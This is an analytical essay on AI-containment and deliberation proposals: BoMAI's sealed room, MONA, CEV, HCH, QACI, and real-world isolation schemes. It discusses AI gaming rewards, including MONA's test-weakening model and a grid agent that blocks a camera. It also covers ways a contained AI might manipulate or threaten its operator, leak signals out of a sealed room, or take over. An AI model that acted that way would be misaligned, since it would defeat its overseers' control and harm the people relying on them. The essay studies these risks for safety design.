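The proof also assumes that the true world-model and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities the AI considers from the start. Guaranteeing this requires an AI that considers an enormous range of possibilities, including simulations of the entire world, and no computer could run such an AI. Two other assumptions are easy to overlook, that nobody has tampered with the computer and that the room is really sealed.

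### What "asymptotically" leaves out

The theorem guarantees that a safe episode $i_0$ will arrive, but not when. Until then, the AI may hold a dangerous belief about its reward and act on it. The word *asymptotically* in the titles of the 2019 paper and the forum post means that the guarantee is about what happens in the limit, as the number of episodes grows without bound.

*How BoMAI Might fail*, a critique of the design, illustrates the gap with a thought experiment in which the AI plans to take over the world after the episode ends, and an angel stops it every time. The AI will eventually learn that such plans never work and give them up, so the angel only has to intervene a finite number of times, and the theorem holds. Without the angel, the AI may succeed on its first attempt.

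The designers answer informally that the AI's experience should teach it early on that opening the door means no more reward, and that the mentor could reinforce this lesson. They expect the AI to learn this long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans in the outside world, which it never observes directly. Cohen suspects that the AI would be unambitious for its whole existence, but says he put "asymptotically" in the title because that is what he could prove.

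Christiano showed that a guarantee in the limit can mean very little. An early draft of the design penalised world-models for being slow rather than for using a lot of memory. He pointed out that a model could avoid this penalty by computing its predictions for a huge number of episodes in advance and storing them in a table. The theorem would still have been true, but he estimated that the penalty would start to work only after more episodes than any physical process could reach. Cohen agreed this was a problem and later replaced that part of the design.

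Christiano also doubted that the result in the limit needed any such machinery. A false world-model loses credibility each time it wrongly predicts what the AI experiences, and this can happen only so many times. So if nothing irreversible goes wrong first, any dangerous beliefs that affect the AI's behaviour will eventually be discarded through trial and error. Cohen answered that he had wanted a design whose safety did not depend on trying dangerous things first. That is a better aim, but the theorem would also hold for an AI that did try them. Christiano wasn't convinced that the design met this aim, because he thought other features of the world could cause the same trouble as the computer's memory.

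The simplest program that predicts the operator well might simulate intelligent beings. These beings could make accurate predictions until the AI relied on them, then give ones that served their own ends. Cohen put the chance that such models would dominate an early version before the limit at perhaps one in five. He considered that very high and conceded the point.

### Ideas that leave with the operator

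Even if the theorem held from the first episode, the operator would eventually leave the room. *How BoMAI Might fail* gives the example of a very convincing argument that people should do whatever AI systems want. Making that argument would be a very effective way for the AI to get full reward from the operator, who might then repeat it to everyone else. The AI would not have intended the argument to spread, and no term in its formula would have rewarded it for that.

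Cohen relied on the difference between effects an AI tries to produce and effects that merely happen. He argued that optimisation leads to surprising results, but that surprises are unlikely by default without it. The AI would choose its argument for its effect on one person in the room. An operator who came out devoted to the AI would probably be no more able to take over the world than most other people with an unusual cause.

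Dai worried less about an operator seizing power than about a persuasive bad idea spreading from the operator and spoiling much of humanity's future. Cohen agreed that an AI trying to cause this would probably succeed, but doubted it would happen by accident. He didn't think even Christianity was infectious or harmful enough to count as a precedent.

Cohen's reply is more convincing about whether an idea would do harm than about whether it would spread. Nothing in the room selects for ideas that do damage. But an argument that persuades a careful operator who has been warned about manipulation will probably persuade many other people too, so the AI is selecting for much of what makes an idea spread. Neither man had evidence on the separate question of how persuasive today's systems are.

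The AI could also threaten the operator, for example by saying that something terrible will happen outside unless it receives full reward. Cohen and colleagues take this more seriously than deception, because an AI that doesn't care about the outside world has no reason to call off a threat. However, the AI could carry out the threat only through the operator, who can prevent this by going home and doing nothing. This answer holds as long as the operator remembers it and can tell which actions would help carry out the threat.

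### Fixing the room after each failure

The designers' general reply is that manipulation isn't catastrophic, so people can change the setup and try again. Cohen suggested dividing the room in half. One operator would talk to the AI, and another would watch the first for signs of hypnosis, with no power except to end the episode.

Dai thought that repeated attempts would make a disaster more likely. Suppose there are twenty ways to manipulate an operator, and one of them would do lasting damage outside the room. If the designers abandon the project after the first case of manipulation, and the AI is equally likely to use any of the twenty, the risk is 5 per cent. If they instead block each method they discover and start again, and it takes ten rounds to get a useful answer, the risk is 50 per cent. (The numbers are mine to illustrate his argument.)

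Cohen disagreed. He thought manipulation aimed at reward within the episode was unlikely to be catastrophic in any round, because the AI would gain nothing from the catastrophe. Who is right depends on how many of the twenty methods are dangerous. If none are, ten rounds are as safe as one, but nobody can count the dangerous methods in advance.

Training the operator to resist manipulation would also make other routes to the reward, such as breaking out of the room, more attractive to the AI. The participant who doubted that BoMAI would solve hard problems therefore saw an easily manipulated operator as a safeguard, since an AI that can get full reward by talking has no need to try anything worse. Cohen replied that the setup is safe because the AI has no goals outside the room, but agreed that the participant would be right if the room were not secure.

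### Blocking every channel

The seal has to be much more secure than a locked door, because the AI's indifference to the outside world depends on it. If the AI could send a signal out and get a benefit back before the episode ended, influencing the outside world could again add to its total reward for the episode. This is why an AI with no wish to escape still needs an elaborate box, which some readers had questioned.

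In the proposed room, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a layer of concrete, another near-vacuum, and more concrete with a metal cage that blocks electromagnetic signals. The computer is built into the inner concrete wall. The operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* puts the cost within the budget of a nation or a large company, and the danger to the operator well below that of coal mining.

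Vibration is the hardest channel to block, because something solid has to hold up the glass box. The designers would dampen the vibrations and mask the rest with random noise. They also consider neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, but dismiss them because a human body stops only about one every few years.

All this depends on a list of the ways information can travel, drawn from known physics, and on assumptions about what a person can do with only their body and clothes. *How BoMAI Might fail* argues that the equipment in the room offers more opportunities than the designers allowed for. A very capable AI might also know physics that the designers don't. The dispute is about a design, since nobody has built the room.

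### Attempts to get true answers

The 2021 paper adds two variants meant to reward correct answers instead of convincing ones. One puts two AI systems in the room to argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. The debate is intended to make each system expose the other's false arguments.

Dai asked what the operator should do if one AI warns that the other is manipulating them and that they must stop reading. Cohen suggested that the operator should obey, but give the AI that raised the alarm only a 25 per cent chance of winning. Dai pointed out that a manipulator would then win three times in four even after being caught. Cohen then relied on the assumption that manipulation is harder to carry out than to expose. Dai found no argument for this in the original proposal for AI debate, and Cohen had none to add.

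In the other variant, the AI is scored on the accuracy of the operator's forecast instead of being rewarded by the operator. After talking to the AI, the operator states how likely some event is. If the event happens, the AI scores $\log 0.9$, or about −0.11, for a forecast of 90 per cent, and about −0.69 for a forecast of 50 per cent. The AI treats the record of what happened as something it can't influence, so it has no reason to rig the result, and misleading the operator would usually lower its score.

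This is probably the more promising variant for making an operator trustworthy, because it uses events outside the room as the check. But it works only for questions that events eventually settle, such as whether a drug will suppress a protein. Deliberators would face questions like what values future AI systems should serve, which events do not settle.

### From the sealed room to MONA

BoMAI is now mainly of historical interest, though its designers hoped its safety features would carry over to practical systems. The closest later work on trained systems is probably *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), published in 2025 by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

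Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if high reward follows several steps later, so a system can learn to set up a trick early and get reward for it later. MONA credits each action only with the reward for that action. An overseer bases this reward on how good the action looks for the future, which keeps the system useful on long tasks. The overseer does the long-term planning, and the AI learns to do what the overseer approves of now.

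In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, it was judged on the tests alone and gained nothing from making the program easier to write. In another experiment, an agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more boxes, while MONA did not.

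These results are evidence that myopia can prevent tricks that take several steps, even when the overseer can't recognise them, but they come from small, artificial tasks. MONA also shares BoMAI's main weakness, because a single message that fools the overseer still earns approval. If the overseer can't tell which actions will turn out well, the AI may never learn good plans it would have found through ordinary training.

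### How today's agents differ

Today's AI agents differ from BoMAI in ways that weaken its guarantee. They learn from huge amounts of text before anyone gives them a task, so they start out knowing a great deal about the outside world. The informal argument about early episodes depends on the opposite order, with the AI learning the rule about the door before it learns about the world. Today's agents also browse the web, run programs and use other tools while they work, so something they do in the outside world can help them before the task is over. Many keep notes from one session to the next.

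It is also less clear what trained agents are trying to achieve. BoMAI maximises its formula because its designers define it that way, whereas training only strengthens whatever habits happened to earn reward. A commenter on *How BoMAI Might fail* argued that a trained agent isn't motivated to maximise reward, so it might never look for a way out of the box. The critic replied that "maximise the current in this wire of the reward circuit" is a simple habit that would also have scored perfectly in training. If the commenter is right, an agent might not manipulate its operator even when doing so would earn more reward, but training it on short episodes would not guarantee that it had only short-term aims.

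A company could still put one of these agents in a sealed room with an operator. The theorem would not apply to that agent, so the people outside would be relying on the walls and on an operator who had spent the day listening to the agent and might have been influenced by it.

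## Could the isolated deliberators be simulated or hypothetical people?

No precaution can make an operator forget what a contained AI has told them. Living deliberators also grow old, and everyone else has to wait for them. Some writers have therefore proposed replacing the living group with a description of one. They would give an AI the goal of doing whatever certain people would recommend after thinking for a very long time in good conditions. The AI would work out what they would recommend without the deliberation taking place, much as an engineer can calculate the load at which a bridge would collapse without collapsing it.

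Hypothetical deliberators exist only in a definition, so whoever writes it can specify any length of deliberation and any degree of isolation. The deliberators could think for a thousand years without delaying anyone, and nobody could bribe them. But the definition has to pick out the right people, and the AI has to work out their answer correctly.

### What all of humanity would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an early proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He began with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives Fred box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred wants in the fuller sense, which here is box B.

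On harder questions, giving Fred one missing fact would not be enough. The AI would model each living person in as much detail as it needed and estimate what they would want after learning more, thinking for a year, or growing up for another fifty years. It would act where these improved versions of people strongly agreed. Yudkowsky described this as what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

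The imagined group consists of everyone alive, and its members interact with one another. Yudkowsky did not want the AI to predict what people would become if they decided alone in a padded cell, because social life is part of what makes them kinder. The AI could leave out influences that people would not want to shape them, such as trash-talk television. No real facility could give its residents the company of all humanity while removing the bad influences.

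Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be much more cautious about acting on a prediction than about holding back because of one. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. He thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the predictions became too chaotic, he wanted the AI to call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

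The result would first determine what should replace the original process, so the programmers would not have to get everything right on the first attempt. Yudkowsky accepted that if 80 per cent of people were still selfish after all this improvement, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He still refused to include a bill of rights, because its author would be imposing their own morality on everyone else.

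Yudkowsky's possible safeguard was a living person, the "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This would put a trusted human at the end of a process meant to avoid relying on any one person's wisdom. Yudkowsky thought the safeguard would be hard to set up safely, and he wasn't sure it was necessary. A judge might also veto an improvement. For example, he suggested that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000.

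### One person with an enormous computer

Yudkowsky described what he wanted but not how to compute it. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to give an exact definition. "Indirect normativity", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying a way to find out what is valuable instead of listing valuable things. Christiano imagined one person in a favourable setting with an extremely powerful computer, who can study, run programs and perhaps simulate some colleagues for as long as they like.

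Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, put the central idea briefly: the utility of an outcome is how good he would judge it to be after idealised reflection. In simplified notation, this is

$$U(w) = R(H, E, w)$$

where $w$ is an outcome, $H$ is a mathematical model of the person and $E$ is the imagined setting. $R$ is the score between 0 and 1 that the person would finally report for that outcome. The AI then chooses the action

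$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid a)\,\mathbb{E}[U(w)]$$

Here $P(w \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $w$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over what the person would report, which the AI has to estimate.

The AI may have to act before it has worked out what the imagined person would say, even though that person has unlimited time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI could irreversibly rebuild the world's economy today. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance the person would score the result 1 and a 30 per cent chance they would score it 0, so the expected score is 0.7. If it expects a score of 0.95 from waiting until it can predict the person better, it should wait. But if there is a 40 per cent chance that a rival will meanwhile cause an outcome scoring 0, the expected score from waiting falls to 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.57, and the AI should act on its guess.

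Christiano justified the arrangement by arguing that people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on surviving it and leave as much philosophy as they can to someone with more time. One reader thought it absurd to hand a problem to large numbers of non-existent people on non-existent computers when living people could just try to solve it. Another replied that the AI would only have to reason about the imagined process, not run it. But the AI might find no way to predict the result without running the process, and it would then have an incentive to seize enormous computing resources to work out its own goal.

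Readers also found that the person might need to be isolated from the AI they were instructing, because they might simulate it to see how it would respond to different instructions. The simulated AI could then behave in whatever way would lead the person to give it an easily satisfied goal. One reader suggested reversing AI containment, so that the imagined process receives nothing from the AI and does not run a copy of it. But the person might later decide that they understood enough to relax this rule, and nobody outside could stop them.

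Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that wasn't obviously terrible. He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

### Copies consulting copies

The person in the 2012 proposal might have to think for far longer than anyone has lived. Christiano's later approach divides the thinking into shorter pieces. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, he points out that the answer to one question usually depends on the answers to many others. For example, the length of a flight depends on the competence of the crew, which depends on the competence of each member. He defines his considered judgement as what he would say after a few days' work, with all the usual tools and some extra help.

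*Humans consulting HCH* describes an exact version of such help. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH".

If each Hugh asks ten questions, down to five levels below the first, there are 111,111 Hughs. If each works for only an hour, together they do more than sixty working years of thinking, though none of them sees the whole problem.

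Developers could approximate this by training a system to predict what a person would say after consulting the system itself. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) said that such a system could be no more capable than its prediction algorithm, and might be less capable. He also thought a more guarded person would produce a system more likely to reflect their interests but less able to do useful work.

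A reader objected that more than one set of answers may fit the definition. For example, if Hugh always repeats the machine's answer, a machine that always answers yes and one that always answers no both fit. Stopping at a fixed level avoids this, but the Hughs at the last level then have to answer without a machine's help.

### Changing the question on a past day

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI (pronounced "quashy"), uses a real person in the past. That person receives a question in a computer file, works on it for a set interval (such as a day), and saves an answer in another file. The AI later has to work out what the second file would have contained if the first had contained a different question, such as what the AI should do. If the person did this before the AI existed, the AI can't have influenced them.

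A day is far too short to settle such a question, but the answer could contain notes and a new question, which the AI would use to start another version of the same day. About 365,000 of these days add up to a thousand years of thought, and the same rested person begins each one. This is presumably why *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* has a heading for QACI as a way to implement the long reflection or coherent extrapolated volition.

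Leake and Persson, of the research group Orthogonal, wrote the proposal out as mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*. One difficulty is telling the AI which files to consider. The AI has to find two particular pieces of data in a mathematical description of the whole universe and then calculate what would follow from changing one of them.

In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, the AI makes a single decision, which can be to run itself again with different inputs. The imagined past user would also answer some open theoretical questions, such as how an agent should reason about a world it is part of. The sketch relies on a measure of simplicity based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No computer can calculate this in general, so a working system would have to approximate it.

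### Can many short contributions replace a long one?

HCH and QACI both depend on people making progress on a large problem when each contributes only a little. Ought, a research non-profit, studied this approach, which it called "factored cognition", with real participants between about 2018 and 2020. In one set of experiments, programmers took turns at mathematical puzzles, each working for ten minutes and leaving notes for the next person to continue from. They solved some of the puzzles this way, but the trials were exploratory and are weak evidence about how much understanding people lose at each handover.

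Another Ought experiment, published in January 2020, used short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. Together, they could expose some false claims by finding an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

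Small error rates become serious when an argument has many steps. If people judge each step correctly 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will get every step of a twenty-step argument right only about one time in eight. Copies of one person might do better than strangers because they would understand each other's notes, but they would also share blind spots. Ought's tasks had answers that the researchers could check, so the experiments show little about whether this method would work for a question like what people owe to future generations.

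### Is it still the same person?

A definition may fail to pick out the intended person. One way to define a person is to record what they do and take the simplest model that reproduces it. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warned that if the universe follows simple laws, the shortest description of a person's behaviour may be a description of the whole universe, which gives the AI no separate model of the person. If a more powerful agent is simulating the person, the description may pick out that agent's simulation instead. The agent could behave like the person until its answer mattered, much like the simulated beings Cohen worried about in BoMAI.

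In a reply to *What is paul-boxing?*, a commenter who is evidently Christiano wrote that later ideas had mostly replaced this approach. He doubted that the fragility of minds was much of a problem, because if a small mistake in a model makes it behave strangely, people can compare it with the real person and quickly rule it out. He preferred to use imperfect descriptions of people only to identify whom the AI should ask, rather than to define their values directly.

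This is reassuring about errors that show up in ordinary behaviour, but nobody has observed a person thinking for a thousand years or living with a computer of almost unlimited power. Two models that make the same predictions about everything Anna says this week could make completely different predictions about what she would conclude under those conditions. Even with an exact copy of her brain today, we wouldn't know whether the conclusion was still hers in any sense she would accept now.

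### Who checks the prediction?

If the AI really has the goal in the definition, it has good reason to predict the deliberators accurately, because an inaccurate prediction would lead it to choose worse actions by its own standard. In a discussion of the 2012 proposal, one commenter described the hope that an AI as intelligent as people could work out roughly what the imagined process would conclude, since people can reason about it themselves. The AI might do this partly by realising it could watch or ask people. The commenter had doubts about whether this would work.

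During the intermediate period, however, nobody can be sure that the AI has that goal. It might have learned to give answers its developers like and attribute them to the hypothetical deliberators. People can question living deliberators or read their notes, but only the AI can report what hypothetical ones would conclude. Hypothetical deliberators are therefore not a trusted resource during this period.

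*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes indirect approaches of this kind as kicking the can down the road. That is a little harsh, since an exact goal would still be useful if someone found a reliable way to make an AI pursue it. But the proposals would depend on solving much of the alignment problem first. A Last Judge could reject a result that looked terrible, though a capable and dishonest AI could mislead the judge about it.

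### Madness and capture

Someone who deliberates alone for centuries might go mad, and an author can't prevent this just by defining the setting as favourable. The effects of real isolation give some reason for concern, though nobody has been isolated for nearly that long. The imagined person could stop when they noticed a problem, but they might lose the ability to notice it. Company would help, as Yudkowsky recognised, but other people could also spread bad ideas.

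An AI built within the process could also take it over. If the person uses their enormous computer to build an assistant more intelligent than they are, they face the original alignment problem again. The assistant could mislead them and so influence the answer that becomes the real AI's goal. Forbidding such assistants would leave the person with less help on the questions they were supposed to solve.

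Dividing the work into short periods prevents centuries of loneliness, but it doesn't stop harmful ideas from spreading. Suppose one question in 10,000 leads a copy of Hugh to an argument that corrupts whoever reads it. Among 111,111 copies, this would happen about eleven times, and each corrupted copy would report to another Hugh with the same weaknesses. In a QACI chain, one corrupted set of notes could affect every later day. The copies could check each other's work or refuse to read certain answers, but they would then face Christiano's trade-off between being guarded and being useful.

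### When a prediction might be a person

If the AI simulates people in enough detail to predict them, the simulations may be conscious. Keeping them at work for a thousand years could then be imprisonment, and deleting them afterwards could be killing. Real volunteers can ask to leave, but simulated people could do so only if the designers gave them a way to ask and promised to listen.

Yudkowsky replied that people imagine one another without creating anyone, so useful predictions don't have to be detailed enough to be people. He thought an AI might predict what a whole population would agree on even when it couldn't predict each individual. It might be 99 per cent confident, for example, that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would support a proposal. But he acknowledged that a ban on conscious simulations could bias the results, and might even prevent the AI from working out which simulations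 people would consider conscious.

### Brain emulations that really run

A brain emulation would be a program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Unlike the people in these definitions, emulated deliberators would actually run on a computer. They would take time to think, and their conversations could leave records that others could examine. People could ask them to explain their conclusions, and could compare their early answers with those of the living people they were copied from.

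A commenter on *intro to caring about ai alignment as an ea cause* suggested that emulated people could do a great deal of moral and philosophical work in a short time. At a thousand times human speed, they could live through a century in about five weeks. Their values might drift during that century, and an attacker who reached the computer could copy or edit them. They would have a stronger claim to moral protection than a rough prediction of a person would.

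The same commenter said this would be worth attempting only if emulation wasn't too hard to achieve in time and the work didn't speed up AI that is hard to align. The second condition may be hard to meet, because learning how brains work could help developers build better AI. Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, and AI systems capable enough to be dangerous already exist. Unless emulation becomes possible soon, any deliberators whom outsiders can question during the intermediate period will have to be living people.

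## What arrangements for real groups have been proposed, and who would choose the members?

Living deliberators can explain themselves to outsiders, but nobody has designed an arrangement for them in nearly as much detail as the sealed room. The existing proposals are the setting of some stories, two forum posts and one sentence in a published conversation. They isolate people for quite different reasons, and each includes little about who would choose the group. Most discussion of that question is about a separate idea, that a powerful AI should obey a few carefully chosen people.

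### The hidden project in dath ilan

Yudkowsky has written stories about dath ilan, an invented civilisation with people called Keepers, whose job is to think carefully about ideas that may be dangerous to know. A few generations before one of the stories, the highest Keeper and nine senior legislators call a closed emergency session of the 324 representatives. The Keeper tells them that the universe is more dangerous than people had hoped, so several technologies must slow down or stop, with far more surveillance to enforce this. She says that about a fifth of the world's smart people, present and future, should appear to burn out or retire and then work in secret under maximum security. She doesn't give her reasons, because telling even the representatives would add to the risk.

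The secret project aims to solve alignment and to hold back computing until it has done so. Ordinary people in dath ilan learn a good deal of the relevant theory without being told what it is for. In an April Fools' Day piece written as if he came from there, Yudkowsky guesses that this was meant to get as many people as possible to examine the theory. Real deliberators could also share abstract problems without revealing their purpose, but they would struggle to disguise a question like whether to connect a particular AI to the internet.

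Yudkowsky was asked about the biggest problem in dath ilan, his fictional world, and said he assumed its leaders saw human-level AI as a big one because nobody there ever talked about it. He has also confirmed that a figure in the fiction means he thinks dath ilan would solve alignment in 97 per cent of worlds. That figure reflects how much he expects time, talent and coordination to help, but it isn't evidence that a secret project would work in our world, where no institution could remove a fifth of the cleverest people without anyone noticing.

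Even in the fiction, the Keepers' knowledge may not stay secret. They are allowed to bet in some public prediction markets, and one reader pointed out that any bets based on their secret knowledge will reveal some of it.

### The Isolated Island Plan

The "Isolated Island Plan", a forum sketch, argues that powerful organisations depend on secrets, which hacking and spying are making harder to keep. Five people can keep a secret much more easily than a hundred, but an organisation moves faster when a hundred people contribute ideas. The sketch therefore proposes putting a few hundred very trustworthy people on an island, with computers cut off from outside networks, to study safe technological progress. The islanders would keep no secrets from one another, even about what their leaders were doing, but would tell outsiders nothing. After many years, they could vote to share what they had found.

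The author would draw members from both the sciences and the humanities, and from several intellectual circles, so that they didn't all share the same unproven assumptions. Each would have enough money to live there for life and could choose research that the leaders disliked. In a group of a few hundred, members could pick their own friends and partners, which should make them less likely to hide disagreements. In a facility of twelve, people may keep quiet because they have to see each other every day.

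The author still expects the island to become something of an echo chamber and to work more slowly because it lacks outside ideas. The sketch is also meant for readers who think superintelligent AI is a long way off. A project that takes decades would be little help if dangerous systems arrive sooner.

The isolation protects the island's secrets but not the islanders' judgement. Information can still come in, perhaps through a filtered internet connection, so the islanders could read large amounts of AI-written text. Like anyone else, they could also feel rushed by news that a rival was pulling ahead. For others to trust their deliberation, someone would have to restrict incoming information too, which would make the echo chamber worse.

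### People who stay away from the models

The proposal for an unexposed reserve comes from davidad. In the dialogue about whether language models have grasped the good, he and Alfour discussed what long conversations with models do to people. Alfour thought that people adjust to whatever they spend time with, including in their tastes and in whose opinions matter to them, and that intelligence doesn't protect them. Davidad said it would be best if some people refused to engage with the models, "as a hedge against the possibility of memetic compromise", presumably meaning that ideas picked up from the models might distort people's judgement. In late 2024, he had discouraged people from engaging with them at all.

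He didn't follow this advice. He told Alfour that he would have stayed away from models if his only concern had been keeping his own thinking sound, but that some exchange between people and models was best for humanity as a whole. He did not say how many people should refuse to engage, for how long, or what counts as engaging.

A forum commenter who read the dialogue proposed a "strategic reserve" of AI safety researchers who don't talk to models. The commenter thought that either the models had fooled an expert, davidad, into an extraordinary belief, which made the reserve urgent, or he was right and alignment researchers were no longer needed. But davidad could also have been mistaken without the models having fooled him.

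*Take precautionary measures against superhuman AI persuasion* goes further and recommends that people in general minimise their direct use of chatbots. A commenter replied that a chatbot that forgets every conversation can't build up influence over someone the way an acquaintance can. The objection is weaker for chatbots that remember their users. Even a chatbot without memory could push all its users in the same direction.

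Members of the reserve would lack some of the evidence they were supposed to help judge. *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, reports that davidad's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from AI fell from above 70 per cent in 2022 to under 5 per cent, and that he thinks he can't transfer his evidence to other people. In the dialogue, he said that some people with over a thousand hours' experience of language models can get a good sense of a new one in about two hours. If he is right, members of the reserve would lack the experience they need to assess his claim.

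Even listening to that episode would have exposed a member of the reserve to AI-written text, because a model wrote its introduction.

As a narrower precaution, *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* proposes that AI companies let only designated staff with no other relevant access talk to newly trained models.

### A committee between the AI and the world

*The AI Box Box*, a forum post, accepts that somebody has to talk to the AI and proposes limiting what that person can do afterwards. It responds to the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which one person plays a contained AI and tries to talk another, the gatekeeper, into releasing it. The post objects that the gatekeeper is alone and one step away from disaster. Governments leave urgent decisions to executives but give the most important ones to legislatures and courts, where many people take time to argue. The post proposes giving decisions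 about the AI to a similar group.

In one proposed arrangement, one person talks to the AI but can't free it. The only permitted goal is to get help building a more trustworthy AI. This person then makes a brief statement to a committee whose members have never spoken to the AI. If they agree unanimously that the statement concerns only that goal, one of them releases the statement, and the AI stays where it is. Everyone involved takes something that impairs long-term memory, and new people regularly replace them. A hostile AI would have to work through the first person to persuade a committee it can't observe.

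Requiring unanimity makes the committee harder to fool, but it also makes it block more good statements. Suppose each of its nine members would accept a manipulative statement three times in ten, independently of the others. All nine would accept it about once in 50,000 attempts, whereas a majority would accept it about one time in ten. But if each member also wrongly rejects a good statement one time in ten, the unanimous committee will block about 61 per cent of good statements, while a majority vote would block fewer than one in a thousand. The assumption of independence is generous, since all nine hear the same words from the same person.

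Memory loss is the least convincing part. The person has to remember the conversation long enough to report it, so they may still be under the AI's influence when they face the committee. Forgetting also prevents people from learning from the AI's earlier tricks, unless somebody else keeps a record. The author knows of few suitable drugs and suggests alcohol is fairly effective, but admits it would leave people open to manipulation.

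The author also acknowledges that the method is slow, that competition could weaken the safeguards, and that the AI must be securely contained from the start. This was the author's first post on the forum. Nobody appears to have tried the arrangement, even as a game.

| Proposal | Who is isolated from whom | For how long | What may pass in and out | What the group may decide | If members disagree |
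|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dath ilan's hidden project (fiction) | Secret researchers from the public | Presumably until they solve alignment | The public learns basic theory but not the project's purpose | How to solve alignment | Unclear; Keepers and legislators rank above them |
| Isolated Island Plan | A few hundred researchers from everyone else | Many years, possibly for life | Information comes in; nothing goes out before a vote | Their own research, and whether to share it | They vote on sharing; otherwise each follows their own research |
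| Unexposed reserve | Volunteers from advanced AI models | No limit stated | Anything except conversations with models | Nothing; others compare their judgement | Nothing needs settling, and the disagreement is itself informative |
| *The AI Box Box* | The committee from the AI; the person who questions it from any power to release it | One session at a time, with rotation | One brief statement, if approved | Whether to release the statement | One member can block it |

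### Five people and an obedient AI

All four proposals give the group modest powers or leave them vague. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) would give a group far more power. It proposes AI models whose overriding goal is to empower designated people, called principals, to guide, correct and control them. An AI that supports such correction is called corrigible. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, leaves out every other goal, including making the world good, because other goals could give the AI a reason to resist correction. He has said in an interview that essentially no empirical work has followed.

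If such an AI worked, the outcome would depend on its principals. Harms likes to imagine a group of about five people whom various governments have chosen for being wise, benevolent and stable. He doesn't say they would live in isolation, but they would face the manipulation and pressure that isolation is meant to prevent, with much more at stake.

One reader called this a possible dealbreaker, because they did not trust the world's governments to find five such people and weren't sure they could name five themselves. The reader might have changed their mind if two conditions were both met. The first was an AI good enough at philosophy to help the principals be wise and stable, though such an AI might have to be less than fully corrigible. The second was a way of knowing that the principals' benevolence would survive both reflection and power, since someone who is kind while they have little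 influence may only be behaving well until they have more.

Harms agreed about governments. He thought he would have a good chance of finding the right group himself if he had a year, plenty of money and access, and no one trying to pressure him. So whoever chose the group would need a kind of isolation too.

The reader asked how Harms would choose the members, since he would face the same problems as someone testing an AI: nobody can say exactly what wisdom is, people may behave differently once they have power, and some candidates will be trying to pass the test. Harms said there was no trick. He would ask people he trusted whom they would choose, and look for names that came up independently. He would prefer older people who had been through intense pressure without changing deeply, who had little personal stake, and who could change their minds when they heard a good argument. He would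 also want them to differ from one another, because agreement means more when it comes from different people than when it comes from groupthink.

Human candidates have one advantage over a new AI in that they have a record of several decades, which they mostly did not create to pass this test. But Harms admitted that he couldn't reliably choose well if people were trying to manipulate, deceive or pressure him. Anyone known to be choosing the people who will control a superintelligent AI should expect such attempts.

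Harms thinks that if nobody can find acceptable principals, the only option is to stop research on more capable AI. He favours stopping anyway, and offers his proposal for use if developers continue. The reader worried that a hopeful description of five wise governors would make stopping harder. Harms answered that people need a clear idea of success to have a chance of achieving it. Both can be right, but anyone who uses the description should mention that Harms doesn't expect governments to put it into practice.

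### Experts, officials or a lottery

Operators need to recognise a bad answer, which favours choosing experts, but the people who know most about advanced models have usually spent the most time talking to them. In a forum discussion of davidad's views, several commenters worried that AI company staff, especially safety staff, could be among the first people whose judgement the models distort. Colleagues who talk to the same models all day might not notice the change. Many experts also have careers or shares that depend on the companies whose systems they would be judging.

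Officials have legal authority, and voters or courts can sometimes remove them. Isolation weakens this advantage, since voters can't question an official they can't reach. Governments would also have reason to send someone loyal. If five rival states each name one member, each may prefer a reliable advocate to a wise person who might side with a rival, and the members would then negotiate on behalf of their states.

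Nobody can spend years studying citizens drawn by lot or winning their favor, because nobody knows in advance who will be chosen. A lottery also gives every citizen the same chance of serving, which is a claim to legitimacy that a hand-picked group of friends and contacts lacks.

Twelve people are too few to represent a country. If one person in ten holds some view, a random draw of twelve will miss that view about 28 per cent of the time, while a draw of 150 will almost never miss it. Refusals are harder to fix. If 1,000 people are invited to spend a year in a closed facility and 30 accept, few of the 30 will have small children or a sick parent. The organisers can balance the group by age, sex and region, but not easily by willingness to live under guard. Many people drawn by lot will also have used chatbots already, so they couldn't serve in a reserve.

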